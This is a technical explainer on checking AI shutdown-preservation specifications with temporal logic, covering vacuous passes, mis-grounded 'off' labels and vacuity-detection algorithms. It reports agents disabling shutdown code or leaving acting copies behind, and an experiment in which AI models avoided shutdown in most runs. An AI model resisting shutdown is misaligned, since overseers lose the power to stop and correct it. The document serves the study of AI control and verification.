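# Vacuous satisfaction and mis-grounded propositions in shutdown-preservation specifications

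## What a shutdown-preservation specification says

A shutdown-preservation specification is a formula in temporal logic, which deals with how facts change over time. The formula is true of an AI system if people can always shut the system down or override it. To check this, engineers describe the system and its surroundings mathematically and run a model checker, a program that works through every course of events the description allows. A positive result proves that the formula holds for that description, including in situations nobody thought to test.

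In such a proof, the model checker can report success for the wrong reason. The formula may concern what follows a shutdown request when the description leaves no way for a request to occur, which makes the result a vacuous pass. The proposition "off" may be true while the system is still acting, in which case the proposition is mis-grounded, meaning that it doesn't match the fact it stands for. Or the description may contain a route to shutdown that the real operator does not have.

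### World model, specification and verifier

Proofs of this kind belong to guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes as having three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world around it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The paper argues for this approach on the grounds that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, since testers may miss a serious failure and a system might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

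The world model is included because safety depends on outcomes. Without one, engineers can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. They could verify when the system outputs the message "shutdown complete", for example, but not whether the machine has stopped. The model can leave out some details, but it must be fine-grained enough to express the specification. It also doesn't have to predict human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating that behaviour as nondeterministic, which means the model lists the things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier has to check them all.

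"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications on an eight-level scale, from none at all to a complete account of what humans want, and places a hand-written formula for one limited property at level 3. Shutdown preservation looks like a good candidate for that level because it seems to need little more than a definition of "off", whereas a rule against harmful advice needs a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of the people who might take the advice.

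Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this effect in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets a specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 37 percent. Shutdown preservation has no final step, so the bound falls to zero over an unlimited future. The calculation also assumes that the specification means what its writers intended.

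### The informal requirement

The wish behind these formulas is older than the framework. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and listed four marks of such an agent:

- It at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
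- It tends to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, or at least to report the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

They then studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal.

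Simple reward schemes fail here, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an uninterrupted run is worth 10 to the agent and the programmers will press the button with probability one half. The agent can lower that probability to one in ten or raise it to nine in ten, but doing either reduces the value of an uninterrupted run to 9. The agent then does better by making the press less likely if shutting down on request earns less than 7.75, and by provoking the press if it earns more than 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved the general result and knew of no scheme that met all their conditions.

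Later work often kept the button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for example, requires a corrigible agent to shut down willingly when someone presses the button, not to stop humans from pressing it, and not to seek to press it itself. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaced the button with shutdown requests, which may or may not come through a button. In his wording, the agent shuts down in circumstances C when requested to do so, does not try to prevent such requests in C, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He also left out the ban on causing requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

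Referring to a shutdown request instead of a button press makes the requirement more general and harder to formalise. A button press is one physical event, but a request could be an email, a spoken order or a command typed by someone without authority, so whoever writes the specification must decide which of these count.

A temporal-logic formula captures only part of this, because it can express which situations can follow which, but not incentives or attempts. It can directly express two of the wishes, that the ability to shut the system down is preserved and that the system shuts down on request. Thorstad considers only questions close to the second and sets preservation aside. A specification writer who cares about both needs a formula for each.

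### A model with six states

In the simplest setting, the world model is a Kripke structure, which consists of a finite set of states, transitions between them, an initial state, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions true there. A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the transitions. Every state has at least one successor, so a state in which nothing further happens has a transition to itself.

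Model A is a Kripke structure for an AI system with a shutdown switch. Its labels are *run* (the system, or a copy of it, is acting), *req* (a shutdown request has arrived), *ack* (the shutdown routine has reported success) and *cut* (the switch is disconnected). The initial state is s0.

| State | Situation | Labels | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Working | run | s0, s1, s3 |
| s1 | Request received | run, req | s2 |
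| s2 | Off | ack | s2 |
| s3 | Working with the switch disconnected | run, cut | s3, s4 |
| s4 | Request received with the switch disconnected | run, req, cut | s5 |
| s5 | Shutdown routine has reported success, but a copy still acts | run, ack, cut | s5 |

*Off* abbreviates "not run", so it is true only in s2. This is the model's only intervention state, meaning a state in which the specification counts the system as shut down or overridden. The label *ack* cannot replace *off*, because *ack* is true in s5, where *off* is false.

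From s0 the system can go on working, receive a request or lose its switch. The model gives no probabilities and does not record who causes the step to s3, so an engineer's mistake looks the same as a deliberate act by the system. Soares and colleagues listed disabling the shutdown code and building new agents without shutdown buttons among the options open to a sufficiently capable agent. States s3 and s5 represent these two options in simplified form.

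Two variants serve for comparison. Model B removes the transition s0→s3, so the switch stays connected and the system can never reach s3, s4 or s5. Model C keeps s0→s3 but replaces s4→s5 with s4→s3, so once the switch is disconnected, the system ignores each request and goes back to work.

### The operators and the two forms

The formulas are in computation tree logic, or CTL. According to the textbook pages in the course slides of Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, Clarke and Emerson originally used it for model checking, as did Queille and Sifakis in a slightly different form. Its temporal operators come in pairs of letters. The first letter is A, for all paths from the present state, or E, for at least one. The second is X (in the next state), F (now or at some later point) or G (now and at every later point). In Model A:

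- EX req is true in s0, because one of its next states is s1. AX req is false there, because the others carry no request.
- EF off is true in s0, by way of s1 and s2.
- AF off is false in s0, because the system can stay in s0 for ever. It is true in s1, whose only successor is s2.
- AG run is true in s3: once the switch is out, something is acting at every later point on every path.

Nesting the pairs gives the two main forms of shutdown-preservation specification.

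**AG EF off** is true if from every reachable state some path leads to a state where the system is off. The formula requires only that shutdown stay reachable, so a system that never shuts down can still satisfy it. Engineers know this pattern from other machines, and *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) uses the name "resettability" for the property that the reset state can always be reached.

AG(request → AF off) is true if, whenever a request holds, every path from there eventually reaches a state where the system is off. It sets no deadline for reaching that state. The pattern is common in work on AI agents. For example, *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) defines 30 properties for systems in which one agent takes a user's request and delegates the work. The first, AG(request → AF response), requires that every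 user prompt eventually produces a response.

Neither form implies the other. If we add a transition s1→s0 to Model B, the system can ignore a request and keep working. AG EF off still holds because the system can still reach s2 from every state, but AG(req → AF off) fails on the path that alternates between s0 and s1 forever. If we instead delete s0→s1 from the original Model B, the system works forever and can never reach s2. AG EF off then fails, but AG(req → AF off) holds because no request ever arrives.

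The AG at the front is easy to omit. Allegrini and colleagues describe one of their properties as saying that a state in which the agent replies to the user can always be reached, but their formula uses EF without AG, which requires only that a reply be possible from the start. Model A would satisfy a shutdown specification with the same mistake, because EF off is true in s0 even though the system can move to s3 and never be off again.

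Both forms consider whether a path is possible but not how likely it is, which is a strict standard for a system that behaves randomly. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen AI models that asking for the next problem in a task would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models, all since superseded, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt that urged compliance reduced this to 2 percent in one of them, OpenAI's o3. A Google DeepMind team separately eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. Even a 2 percent chance of avoiding shutdown makes AG(req → AF off) false in a world model that includes it. Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) allows a weaker requirement. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that its operator P≥p[φ] means φ holds with probability at least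 p. A requirement that each request lead to shutdown with probability at least 0.95 would tolerate a 2 percent failure rate. The plain forms are enough for Models A, B and C, which contain no probabilities.

### Checking the models by hand

A CTL model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. In the procedure taught at RWTH Aachen, it computes the set of states where each subformula is true, then checks whether the initial state is in the set for the whole formula. For six states, this takes a few lines.

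In Model A, the proposition *off* is true in s2. To check AG EF *off*, a model checker first finds the states where EF *off* is true. It marks s2, then marks every state with a marked successor, and repeats this until nothing changes. This adds s1 and then s0, but never s3, s4 or s5, whose transitions lead only to one another. For the outer AG, the checker starts from the marked set {s0, s1, s2} and removes any state that has a successor outside it. It removes s0 because s3 is a successor of s0. The remaining set, {s1, s2}, does not contain the initial state, so the formula fails, with the step from s0 to s3 as the counterexample.

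We next check AG(req → AF off). To find the states that satisfy AF off, we mark s2 and then any state whose successors are all marked, which adds only s1. The implication req → AF off is therefore false only in s4, where a request holds and the system will never be off. We remove s4, then s3, which can move to s4, then s0, which can move to s3. This leaves {s1, s2, s5}, so the formula fails again. The counterexample is the path s0, s3, s4, followed by s5 forever.

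In Model B, s0 no longer leads to s3, so the last step of both calculations does not remove s0, and both formulas hold. In Model C, the path in the second counterexample now alternates between s3 and s4, but both formulas fail as they did in Model A.

| Model | States where AG EF off is true | States where AG(req → AF off) is true | Result in s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | s1, s2 | s1, s2, s5 | both fail |
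| B | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s1, s2, s5 | both hold |
| C | s1, s2 | s1, s2, s5 | both fail |

State s5 is in the middle column even though a copy of the system is acting there and nobody can stop it. AG(req → AF off) is true in s5 because no request holds in s5 or in any state reachable from it.

### Why AG EF off needs branching time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a well-known alternative to CTL, has F and G but no E. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a model satisfies the formula if every path from the initial state does. AG(req → AF off) is equivalent to the LTL formula G(req → F off), but no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF off.

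Mike Gordon gave a short proof in his Cambridge lectures, and it carries over to Model B. Delete the transition s0→s1, so that the only path left is s0 for ever. That path was already a path of Model B, so any LTL formula true of Model B is still true after the deletion. AG EF off was true before and is false now. No LTL formula can therefore be equivalent to it. (LTL has strengths of its own: it can express that on every path some proposition is permanently true from some point on, which CTL cannot.)

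Notes from IRIF, a computer-science institute in Paris, contain another proof, which uses two structures with the same labelled runs. Models A and B also have the same labelled runs if an observer records only whether *run* is true. In both, the system either runs for at least two steps and then stays off, or runs forever. The observer cannot detect the loss of the switch, because a system that can't be stopped produces the same record as one that could be stopped but never is. Yet AG EF off is false in A and true in B.

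Logs that record only when a system was running cannot establish that it could have been shut down, however many there are. The evidence has to come from the structure of the model, specifically from transitions that the system may never take. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the model and its labels are accurate.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, Ammann expects AI agents to produce more proofs than any human could read. She writes that as this happens, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people must audit those.

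Model B passes for good reasons. A request can occur in it, *off* is true only where nothing is acting, and every request leads to shutdown. But the model checker returns only "true", and it can return the same result for a model without requests or with a badly chosen label for "off". The result alone therefore doesn't show why a model passed.

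## How model checkers detect vacuous passes

One way to detect a vacuous pass is to change the formula and rerun the model checker. If some part of the formula makes no difference to the result, the pass is vacuous, and the engineers have probably proved less than they intended. Most industrial model-checking tools now include such a check, according to *Timed vacuity*, a paper that extends it to logics with real-time deadlines.

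### Antecedent failure

The oldest form of the check detects antecedent failure in formulas with an "if" condition. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, credit the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant's 1994 work on verifying a microprocessor. The formula AG(p → q) suffers from antecedent failure in a model if its antecedent, p, is true in no reachable state. The implication then holds in every reachable state, whatever q stands for.

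Once we delete s0→s1, Model B passes AG(req → AF off) vacuously because no request can occur. The result doesn't depend on the shutdown mechanism. The formula would still pass if we also redirected s1 back to s0, which would make the system ignore any request it got.

Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the environment, which is the part of the model that represents the design's surroundings. For formulas that passed non-vacuously, the team had the model checker produce an example run, and they found a problem in about 10 percent of cases by reading these runs. These figures come from one company's work on circuits, so they can't be used as a rate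 for AI world models.

### When a part of a formula matters

Antecedent failure applies only to implications. Beer and colleagues extended the idea to other parts of a formula, where a part is any piece that is itself a formula. The parts of AG(req → AF off) are req, off, AF off and req → AF off. A part *affects* the formula in a given model if replacing that part with some other formula changes whether the whole formula is true in the model. A formula passes *vacuously* if it is true in the model and at least one of its parts does not affect it.

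Read literally, this definition requires a test for every formula that could serve as a replacement, and there are infinitely many. For a part that occurs only once, polarity reduces them to a single test. The argument has four steps:

1. In a fixed model, a part matters only through the set of states where it is true. Replacing *off* in Model B amounts to replacing the set {s2} by some other set of states.
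2. If we enlarge the set for *off*, the sets for EF off, AF off, AG off and EX off can grow or stay the same, but they cannot shrink. A path that visits the smaller set also visits the larger one. "And" and "or" behave in the same way.
3. Negation reverses the direction. The more states satisfy *req*, the fewer satisfy "not req". An implication p → q is short for "not p, or q", so its left side stands under a negation.
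4. Now follow a part outwards through the formula. If it stands under an even number of negations, its polarity is positive: the reversals cancel, and enlarging its set can never turn the whole formula from true to false. If the number is odd, its polarity is negative, and enlarging its set can never turn the whole formula from false to true.

The most demanding replacement is therefore *false* for a positive part, because *false* holds in no state, and *true* for a negative part, because *true* holds in every state. If the formula still passes after this replacement, it passes after any other. If it fails, the part affects the formula.

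Kupferman and Vardi turned this argument into an algorithm in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999), for CTL and for CTL*, a richer logic that contains both CTL and LTL. Once a formula has passed, the algorithm replaces one part at a time with *false* or *true*, according to the part's polarity, and runs the model checker on each new formula. If any of the new formulas passes, the original pass was vacuous. The total time is at most that of one model-checking run multiplied by the number of parts. In CTL, one run's time is proportional to the formula's length, so the total grows with the square of the length.

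A model checker can detect vacuous passes by testing only the leaves, the single propositions at the bottom of the formula. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (Purandare and Somenzi, 2002) points out that if no replacement of a leaf passes, no replacement of a larger part will pass either. Suppose AG(req → AF off) still held with AF off replaced by *false*. It would then hold with any formula in its place, including AF false, so replacing the leaf *off* with *false* would already have revealed the vacuous pass.

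### The check applied to Model B

AG(req → AF off) has two leaves, *req* and *off*, if we treat *off* as a leaf. (Replacing *off* by *false* is the same as replacing *run* by *true*.) The leaf *req* is on the left of an implication, so it has negative polarity. Replacing it by *true* removes the condition and leaves AG AF off. The leaf *off* has positive polarity, and replacing it by *false* gives AG(req → AF false). No state satisfies *false*, so this formula reduces to AG(not req), which is true if no request ever arrives.

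The table gives the results for Model B and for two altered versions of it. The original formula passes in all three.

| Replacement | Formula to check | Model B | Model B without s0→s1 | Model B without s0→s0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| req by true | AG AF off | false | false | true |
| off by false | AG(not req) | false | true | false |
| Original pass | AG(req → AF off) | not vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

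In Model B, both new formulas fail. The system can stay in s0 forever, which refutes AG AF off, and it can receive a request in s1, which refutes AG(not req). Both leaves affect whether the formula holds, so the pass is not vacuous.

Without the transition s0→s1, AG(not req) holds. The subformula *off* then has no effect on whether the formula holds, although the fault is the missing request. To trace the fault from the tool's report, an engineer has to know that the consequent of an implication usually becomes irrelevant because the antecedent never holds.

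Without the self-loop s0→s0, the system always receives a request after one step and then shuts down, so AG AF off holds and the condition *req* is redundant. Requests do occur, so this is not antecedent failure. But because the system shuts down on every path, the pass gives no evidence that it would behave differently without a request. A modeller who had forgotten the self-loop could discover the mistake by seeing that *req* is redundant.

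A model checker can never issue such a warning for AG EF off, because AG EF false is false in every model, so a pass never counts as vacuous.

### Interesting witnesses

When a replaced formula fails, the model checker returns a run as a counterexample. In Model B, the counterexample to AG(not req) is s0, s1 and then s2 forever, in which a request arrives and the system turns off. Beer and colleagues called such a run an interesting witness because it shows the original formula being satisfied in a non-trivial way. The IBM team found problems among its non-vacuous passes by looking at runs like this one. A person can check whether the run is what the specification was meant to describe, which they can't do with only a result of "true".

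Kupferman and Vardi used a stricter definition that requires a single run on which every part of the formula matters. Model B has no such run. Any run with a request ends in s2, where *off* stays true, so the formula would hold on that run even without the condition *req*. *req* matters on a different run, the one that stays in s0 forever. A formula can therefore pass non-vacuously in a model even if no single run demonstrates this, and an engineer may need one counterexample for each leaf. For LTL and CTL*, deciding whether a witness in the strict sense exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

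### One chosen part or every part

Beer and colleagues' method covers a restricted set of formulas in which all path quantifiers are A and at most one side of each "and", "or" or implication counts as interesting. It replaces only the smallest interesting part. In AG(req → AF off) that part is *off*, so the method performs the second test in the table and omits the first. It finds the missing requests in Model B without s0→s1, but not the redundant condition in Model B without s0→s0. However, it needs only one extra run, usually on a much simpler formula than the original.

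Purandare and Somenzi used a floating-point multiplier, a circuit that multiplies numbers stored with an exponent, to show that Beer and colleagues' single test can miss vacuous passes. The circuit takes three clock cycles per operation, so the natural formulas for it have the form AG(p → AX AX AX q). With q replaced by *false*, such a formula passes only if p never occurs. Because p did occur in the first cycle, the test reported no problem.

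They then replaced every leaf. The most revealing formula was AG(START ∧ valid(x) ∧ valid(y) → valid(z)). START is true in the first clock cycle, x and y are the inputs, z is the output, and "valid" rules out denormals, a class of very small numbers that the model does not implement. The formula has 24 leaves once "valid" is written out, and 20 of the 24 replacements passed. Examining them led to three findings:

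- The environment never assigned a value to the input that starts the multiplier. The fault lay in the modelled surroundings, as it does when Model B lacks requests.
- The most significant bit of the exponent could be wrong because of an overflow during its calculation. This was a bug in the circuit itself, and it came to light because the check replaced individual propositions instead of whole expressions such as valid(z).
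- The output was valid in every reachable state, whatever the inputs. The condition on the left was redundant, and the engineers could have required the stronger AG valid(z). Only a test of the "uninteresting" side of the implication could find this.

The same check found no bug in a second circuit, which averages the smallest and largest numbers in a stream, but it suggested a stronger specification. The original formula recognised the circuit's reset state by testing every bit of two numbers. The replacements showed that testing the top bit of each was enough. The engineers could add this fact about the circuit to the specification or use it to strengthen the formula.

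In a third example, the check reported nothing useful. In the dining philosophers problem, people around a table share chopsticks with their neighbours, and the formula forbids two neighbours from holding the same one. The formula describes a philosopher as holding either the right chopstick only or both. If the model stores each chopstick as a separate yes-or-no variable, a single variable expresses the same condition, and the check reports the longer wording as vacuous. The two wordings are equivalent, so switching to the shorter one would not improve the verification.

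Purandare and Somenzi also ran the check on 588 formulas in 88 models. Of the formulas, 470 passed, and 100 of those passes (21 percent, close to IBM's figure) were vacuous in at least one leaf. The method of Beer and colleagues could handle 411 of the formulas and flagged 34. Purandare and Somenzi did not count how many of their 100 vacuous passes reflected a mistake, so the higher number does not show that their check found more faults. They judged that most of the vacuous passes led to better verification.

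Their program checks the original formula and all its replacements in one pass from the leaves upwards, sharing the calculations they have in common. It also uses polarity. The states that satisfy a part after a replacement give a lower or upper bound on the states that satisfy the original part, so the program can start searching for the original answer from a good approximation. In the worst case the run time still grows with the square of the formula's length, but in most of the experiments it was close to that of plain model checking, and occasionally it was shorter.

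A pass can survive all these tests and still be weaker than what the model guarantees. Purandare and Somenzi propose trying stronger operators as well as *true* and *false*. In Model B, for example, AG(req → AX off) also holds, because s2 is the only successor of s1, so the specification could demand shutdown at the very next step. The same idea helps to diagnose a failure. In Model A, AG(req → AF off) fails, and so does the weaker AG(req → EF off), because no path leads from s4 to s2. The system in s4 is not just slow to shut down, it has no way to do so. (Coverage, a related technique, alters the model instead of the formula.)

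### A proposition that occurs twice

A shutdown specification may also require that the system stay off once it is off, which is written AG(off → AX off). This formula is harder to check for vacuity because *off* occurs in it with both polarities, first negative and then positive.

Each occurrence is still easy to test separately. Replacing the first with *true* gives AG AX off. Every state has a successor, so AX false never holds, and replacing the second with *false* therefore gives AG(not off). Both formulas fail in Model B, so each occurrence affects the result.

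Deciding whether the proposition *off* matters as a whole is harder, because both occurrences must be replaced with the same thing. The formula holds in every model if both become *true* or both become *false*, so the check has to consider replacements that are true in some states and false in others. For example, replacing *off* with *req* in Model B gives AG(req → AX req), which fails at s1. Kupferman and Vardi showed that the problem is co-NP-complete for CTL subformulas with several occurrences, which is as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is unsatisfiable.

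Another difficulty with the definition is that an engineer could remove a vacuity warning by adding something unrelated to shutdown. In Model B without s0→s1, the system stays in s0 forever. Anything true in s0 now is true at the next step, so AG(off → AX off) passes whichever formula replaces *off*, and the pass is vacuous. If the engineer adds a blinking status lamp, with a proposition *lit* that is true at every other step, AG(lit → AX lit) is false. Replacing *off* with *lit* now changes the result, so the pass no longer counts as vacuous, even though the lamp has no connection with shutdown.

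Armoni and colleagues drew attention to this kind of instability in 2003, arguing that neither irrelevant additions to a model nor an extension of the logic should change the verdict. Under the older definition, some LTL formulas stop being vacuous as soon as the logic gains an operator for "in the previous state", even if they don't use it.

### Trace vacuity and bisimulation vacuity

Their remedy, trace vacuity, unrolls the model into the runs it allows and replaces the part with a fresh proposition x, which can be true or false at each moment regardless of the state. The pass is vacuous only if the formula holds for every such x. In the model that stays in s0 forever, x can be true at the first step and false at the second, which violates AG(x → AX x), so the pass is not vacuous, with or without the lamp. For LTL, this check is in the same complexity class as model checking.

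Gurfinkel and Chechik found that trace vacuity is unstable in branching time. For example, AG(AX run ∨ AX off) requires the present state always to determine whether the system will be running at the next step. If the system stays in s0 forever, each moment has exactly one successor, so the next value of any x substituted for *run* is determined and the pass is vacuous in *run*. If we redraw s0 as two identical states, each with transitions to both, no CTL* formula over the model's propositions can distinguish the two models. But x can now be true in one successor and false in the other, so the pass is no longer vacuous.

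They therefore proposed bisimulation vacuity. Two models are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, with the same labels at each stage, so every CTL* formula has the same truth value in both. A pass is bisimulation vacuous only if the formula holds for every choice of x in the model and in all models bisimilar to it. The verdict then doesn't depend on how someone drew the model or which lamps they added. For LTL, bisimulation vacuity coincides with trace vacuity. If all occurrences of a part have the same polarity, it also coincides with the original definition, and the test with *true* or *false* is enough to determine whether the pass is vacuous.

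Detecting bisimulation vacuity is, in general, as hard as deciding whether any model could satisfy the formula. It is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*, where the exponent can itself grow exponentially.

Gurfinkel and Chechik also identified a large class of formulas that avoid this cost. If a formula has passed and all its path quantifiers are A, a single further run is enough:

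1. Add a new proposition x to the model and let it be true or false at every step, with no constraint. Each old state becomes two, one with x and one without.
2. Put x in place of the part under test, at every occurrence.
3. Run the model checker. The original pass was vacuous in that part exactly if the new formula holds.

The number of states doubles, but the description of the transitions does not grow in the many model checkers that store sets of states as formulas instead of listing them. The method covers AG(off → AX off), and also formulas with E as long as the part under test appears only under A. The cases that still require a lot of computation combine E with mixed polarity, as in AG(off → EX off), which means "once off, it can stay off".

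Stability has a drawback, which AG(off → AX off) illustrates. A free x can always be true now and false at the next step, so AG(x → AX x) fails in every model. The new method therefore never reports AG(off → AX off) as vacuous in *off* when it replaces both occurrences together. In the version of Model B without requests, the system is never off and the formula passes by antecedent failure, but this test gives no warning. Testing only the second occurrence does give a warning, because AG(not off) holds in that model. Gurfinkel and Chechik let the user choose which occurrences to replace, and each one is worth testing separately in a shutdown specification.

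Their definition does not remove every dependence on wording either. In *Semantic Vacuity*, Petric Maretic, Torabi Dasthi and Basin (2015) note that the field has no universally accepted definition and that existing ones can give different verdicts on formulas with the same meaning. For example, AG(req → AF off) passes non-vacuously in Model B. Adding "and (cut or not cut)" inside the brackets keeps the meaning the same but makes the pass vacuous in *cut*. That warning is harmless because it points to a clumsy formula, not a fault in the model.

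A vacuity check applies to the model the engineers wrote, so it can miss a vacuous pass in the real system if that model is too permissive. Engineers often use an abstraction that allows everything the real system can do and some things that it cannot. If a formula containing only A quantifiers passes in the abstraction, it is also true of the real system, and Gurfinkel and Chechik proved that a vacuous pass carries over in the same way. However, a pass that is non-vacuous in the abstraction may be vacuous in the real system. Suppose that Model B is the abstraction and that the real system corresponds to the version without s0→s1. AG(req → AF off) passes non-vacuously in Model B only because Model B includes a request that can never arrive in the real system.

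### Which vacuous passes matter to engineers

Beer and three colleagues had written that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem. Ten years later one of those colleagues, Ben-David, took a more cautious view with Fisman and Ruah in *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007). They noted that engineers do not regard every vacuity detected in practice as a problem, and that detection can be very slow for some logics, so a user might wait a long time for a result of no interest.

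The two statements are easier to reconcile because they describe different checks. The IBM team's original test replaced one chosen part of the formula, which in a formula such as AG(req → AF off) amounts to looking for antecedent failure. Later methods replaced every part, so they also reported redundant wording like that in the dining philosophers formula.

Ben-David, Fisman and Ruah responded by narrowing the check to temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure from a single condition to conditions that unfold over time. Their specifications describe these conditions with regular expressions, patterns for sequences of events. For example, the CTL formula AG(req → AX(req → AF off)) requires that the system eventually goes off if requests arrive at two consecutive steps. In Model B a request can arrive, which meets the first condition, but the next state is always s2, where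 no request holds. The sequence therefore never completes, and the requirement that the system eventually goes off is never tested.

In the researchers' experience, vacuity of this kind always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the formula. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) derives the check from the automaton that represents the formula during model checking, and adds an explanation of why each vacuity arises. In the paper's experiments, the check and the explanations increased run time negligibly. Like the IBM figures, the claim that such vacuity always indicates a problem rests on the experience of the people who designed the check.

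For shutdown specifications, the narrower check misses a useful result. In Model B without s0→s0, a request does arrive, so neither kind of antecedent failure occurs. Only replacing *req* with *true* reveals that the system shuts down on every path. Engineers who verify a chip may have hundreds of formulas and little time for marginal reports, but AG(req → AF off) has two leaves and can produce at most two reports, so a person has time to read both.

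### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write formal properties too, so it is more likely that nobody has thought carefully about each condition. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate security properties for computer chips from their documentation and code. The paper compares this system with eleven earlier ones that apply language models to hardware design or verification, none of which checked for vacuity.

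In tests on eight components from two open-source chip designs, LASA generated 450 properties. The team counted 377 of them as relevant and correct, and the vacuity check removed 20 of these, or about 5 percent. The rate ranged from 3 to 8 percent across components. GPT-4o then translated the remaining 357 properties into a hardware assertion language. It translated most of them directly, but the team had to prompt it again by hand for some. JasperGold, a commercial model checker, then checked the assertions.

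The 5 percent figure is not comparable to IBM's 20 percent. The IBM team counted vacuous passes among formulas that a model checker had already verified, whereas LASA checks for vacuity before verification. The prompts that Ankireddy and colleagues print show that the language model does this check. It receives nine theorems, mostly from Kupferman and Vardi's paper, and must judge whether each property is vacuous.

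By the first theorem, part of a property is irrelevant if replacing it by *true* and by *false* gives the same result in the model. This is the only one of the nine theorems that gives a test a property can pass or fail. The other eight concern how much computation various checks take and how witnesses relate to counterexamples. One of them is that a certain problem is PSPACE-complete.

Vacuity depends on what the chip can do as well as on the wording of the property, so even a correct reading of the first theorem would not be enough. One of LASA's examples requires a counter to decrease by one whenever its value is above 1. Ankireddy and colleagues call this property potentially vacuous, because its condition never holds if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. A model checker can determine whether the counter is stuck by searching the reachable states, while a language model that reads a summary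 of the design can only estimate whether it is.

The 5 percent is therefore the share of its own properties that GPT-4o judged vacuous, after prompts had told it to avoid writing such properties. The true rate could be higher or lower. To measure it, the team would have had to apply the replacements to each proved property and rerun JasperGold, which was already at the end of their pipeline.

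## Intervention states defined too broadly

A shutdown-preservation specification has to define which states count as intervention states. This is easy in Model A, because s2 is the only state in which nothing is acting. A real system has many more candidates, such as a pause, a lock on some of its tools, an operator at the controls, or the end of a task. If the definition includes too many of them, AG EF p can pass in a model where nobody can stop the system, and the standard vacuity check will still report the pass as non-vacuous.

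### Why the check never flags AG EF p

Suppose AG EF p holds in a model, where p is a single proposition. The check replaces p with *false* and tests AG EF false. No state satisfies *false*, so no path can reach such a state, and the formula fails in every model. Replacing the larger subformula EF p gives AG false, which also fails in every model. The check therefore reports every pass as non-vacuous, even if p is true in all states.

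This report is correct by the definition of vacuity: p matters because the formula would fail if p were true nowhere. The check shows that p must be true in at least one state for the specification to hold, but engineers also need to know whether p is true in too many states.

Gurfinkel and Chechik's bisimulation vacuity doesn't help, because it coincides with the original definition when a part has only one polarity. Their earlier paper, *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, turns the vacuity check into a calculation with three truth values, which makes it easy to see why the result never varies. The part under test gets the value M, for "matters". "True and M" is M, because the result depends on the unknown side, while "false and M" is false. Similarly, "false or M" is M and "true or M" is true. The formula is vacuous in that part if the calculation ends in true or false, and non-vacuous if it ends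 in M.

EF p amounts to an "or" over the states a path can reach. With M in place of p, every term is M, so EF M is M in every state. AG is an "and" over the reachable states, and every term is again M, so AG EF M is M in every model, however p is labelled. A failure of AG EF p is also always non-vacuous, since AG EF true passes in every model.

Engineers also lose the example run that helped IBM's team find faults among its non-vacuous passes. Gurfinkel and Chechik point out that a CTL model checker offers no single run as evidence for formulas that mix A and E. They considered a vacuity check essential for these formulas because it can reveal a mismatch between the model and the formula, but for AG EF p the check gives the same answer every time.

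No single run could be enough here. Tripakis (2019) makes the same point about a similar property, "it is possible to recover from any fault", in the lecture slides *Temporal logic, CTL*.

Gurfinkel and Chechik offer a partial remedy by combining evidence for each operator into one explanation. For AG EF off in Model B, the explanation can be the run s0, s1, s2. This run shows that the result depends on *off*, but not that every other state has a route to shutdown. Such an explanation can still expose a bad definition of p. If p is already true in s0, the "route to an intervention state" has no steps, and an engineer who sees it begin and end in the normal working state has good reason to recheck p.

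### Widening a definition never causes a failure

Let q be a proposition that is true wherever p is true, and perhaps elsewhere. If AG EF p holds, every reachable state has a path to a p-state. That p-state is also a q-state, so AG EF q holds. Widening the definition of an intervention state therefore never makes a passing model fail, though it can make a failing model pass. The same is true of AG(req → AF p), because p has positive polarity there too.

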